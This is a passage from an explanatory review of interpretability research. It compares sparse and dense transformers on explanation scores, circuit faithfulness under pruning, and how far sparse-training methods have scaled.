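Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron represented. One dense neuron combined parts of the body, expressions of time and other unrelated patterns. The superposition hypothesis predicts such mixing, but Cammarata reported that small versions of an image network did not mix more unrelated meanings. The experiments are quite different, however, since Cammarata's networks learned from images and did not have to copy a wider layer.

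### Whether the two kinds of measure agree

If structural measures track interpretability, networks that do well on them should also have better explanation scores. Few studies report both for the same networks. The *Sparse Transformer* experiment does, and in it sparser activations went with better detection scores. However, a measure that favours smaller networks would reverse the ranking of the two models with equal loss.

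In the other close comparison, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a language model could describe when a single weight matters. For each weight, they found the tokens where removing it changed the predictions most. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up to 100 short programs to identify such tokens. For example, one program picks out the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

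To test a program, they removed the weight everywhere except at the tokens it picked out, then everywhere except at the other tokens. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns in the first case, and the inverse is the share that returns in the second. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it only at the chosen tokens leaves an increase of 2, and restoring it only at the others leaves 9. Recovery is 0.8 and the inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8. A weight passes at 0.75 if the program picks out at most half of all tokens. For the stricter rate in the table, the average score over ten new samples of text had to pass reliably.

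| Model | Weights set to zero | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | About 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | None | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | None | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The four models ranked in the same order with four different explainers, although the rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points.

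Drori's sparse model has a higher pass rate than the dense model, but fewer of its weights have a clear description. Out of 10,000 weights, the sparse model has about 200 that aren't zero, and about 19 of those pass. In the dense model, about 150 pass. The sparse model's advantage is that it leaves fewer weights unexplained, about 180 compared with about 9,850 in the dense model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their descriptions cover when a weight matters and not what it computes.

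Both studies therefore favour sparsity, but both used small models, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that rarely firing units in image networks were no easier for people to interpret.

The closest evidence on modularity is negative. Zhang measured how well individual neurons and SAE features in vision transformers separated one image class from the rest. Pruning made the weights more modular, but the neurons and features were less selective than in the original model. Retraining without pruning also made neurons less selective, so pruning may not be the cause. Class selectivity also differs from an explanation score, because a neuron that responds to fur would be easy to describe but would separate cats from dogs badly. A direct test would compare explanation scores across networks with equal accuracy but different n-cuts or intrinsic dimensions.

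### Where the complexity can go

Constraining one part of a network may leave computation that is hard to interpret in another part. Korznikov and colleagues constrain only the MLP neurons. They found that a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction, but this count excludes the attention heads, which remain in place. Gao and colleagues constrain all the weights but still found concepts spread over several neurons and activations whose exact size carries information. According to Korznikov and colleagues, the SoLU paper acknowledged that lower activations could hide polysemantic neurons instead of removing them.

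The search for circuits can also find one that scores well but doesn't faithfully explain the model. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, then pruned a sparse model and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the right word more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. In other circuits, pruning away the nodes around a node changed what it detected from what it had detected in the full model.

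Another test used sentences with two people, where the pronoun had to match the first person's gender. In the training examples, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they could not have been using the same method as the model.

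One cause is that removing nodes shrinks the activations and the model's normalisation step then enlarges them, so a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one. Zhang limited the same effect and also compared each circuit with random ones of equal size. The real circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of images, versus at most 68% for the random ones.

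Researchers can also over-optimise a measure. Drori replaced removed activations with zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought the average might have given more faithful ones.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. OpenAI's circuits also passed the reverse test, in which removing them severely damaged performance. Leo Gao, the OpenAI paper's first author, argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zero weights guarantee sparse interactions, without the unwanted connections that overlapping features create. This is an advantage over an approximate replacement such as an SAE, but it doesn't guarantee that a pruned circuit behaves like the full model. A commenter on Drori's post suggested removing subsets of the other nodes, chosen at random or to cause damage, so that a circuit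 couldn't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

Explanation scores could also be used as training targets. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest training networks to increase the share of weights that pass their test. A network trained this way might learn weights that are easy to describe because they respond to simple lists of words, while the harder computation happens in how those weights combine. Checking for this would require a test that isn't part of the training target, such as predicting the network's mistakes.

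### How far the methods have scaled

None of these methods has produced an interpretable model close to the size of current commercial ones. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect this kind of sparsity ever to be as efficient as dense networks. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. Gao and colleagues hope to build a model as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and study it for patterns that larger models share.

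Sparse activations may be cheaper to scale. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths M, measured in multiples of 256 neurons, and fitted the formula

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

According to this fit, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. The fit comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories and may not hold for larger models or more varied text.

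Researchers can also use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a dense model of the same depth, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between them. They replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception, which would take less computing power than explaining the whole dense model.

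Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting also depends on how hard ordinary networks are to interpret. Arora and colleagues found small circuits among the neurons of an ordinary model with eight billion parameters. If most neurons in ordinary models have one main meaning, as Cammarata claims, there is less to gain from training a network to be easier to interpret.
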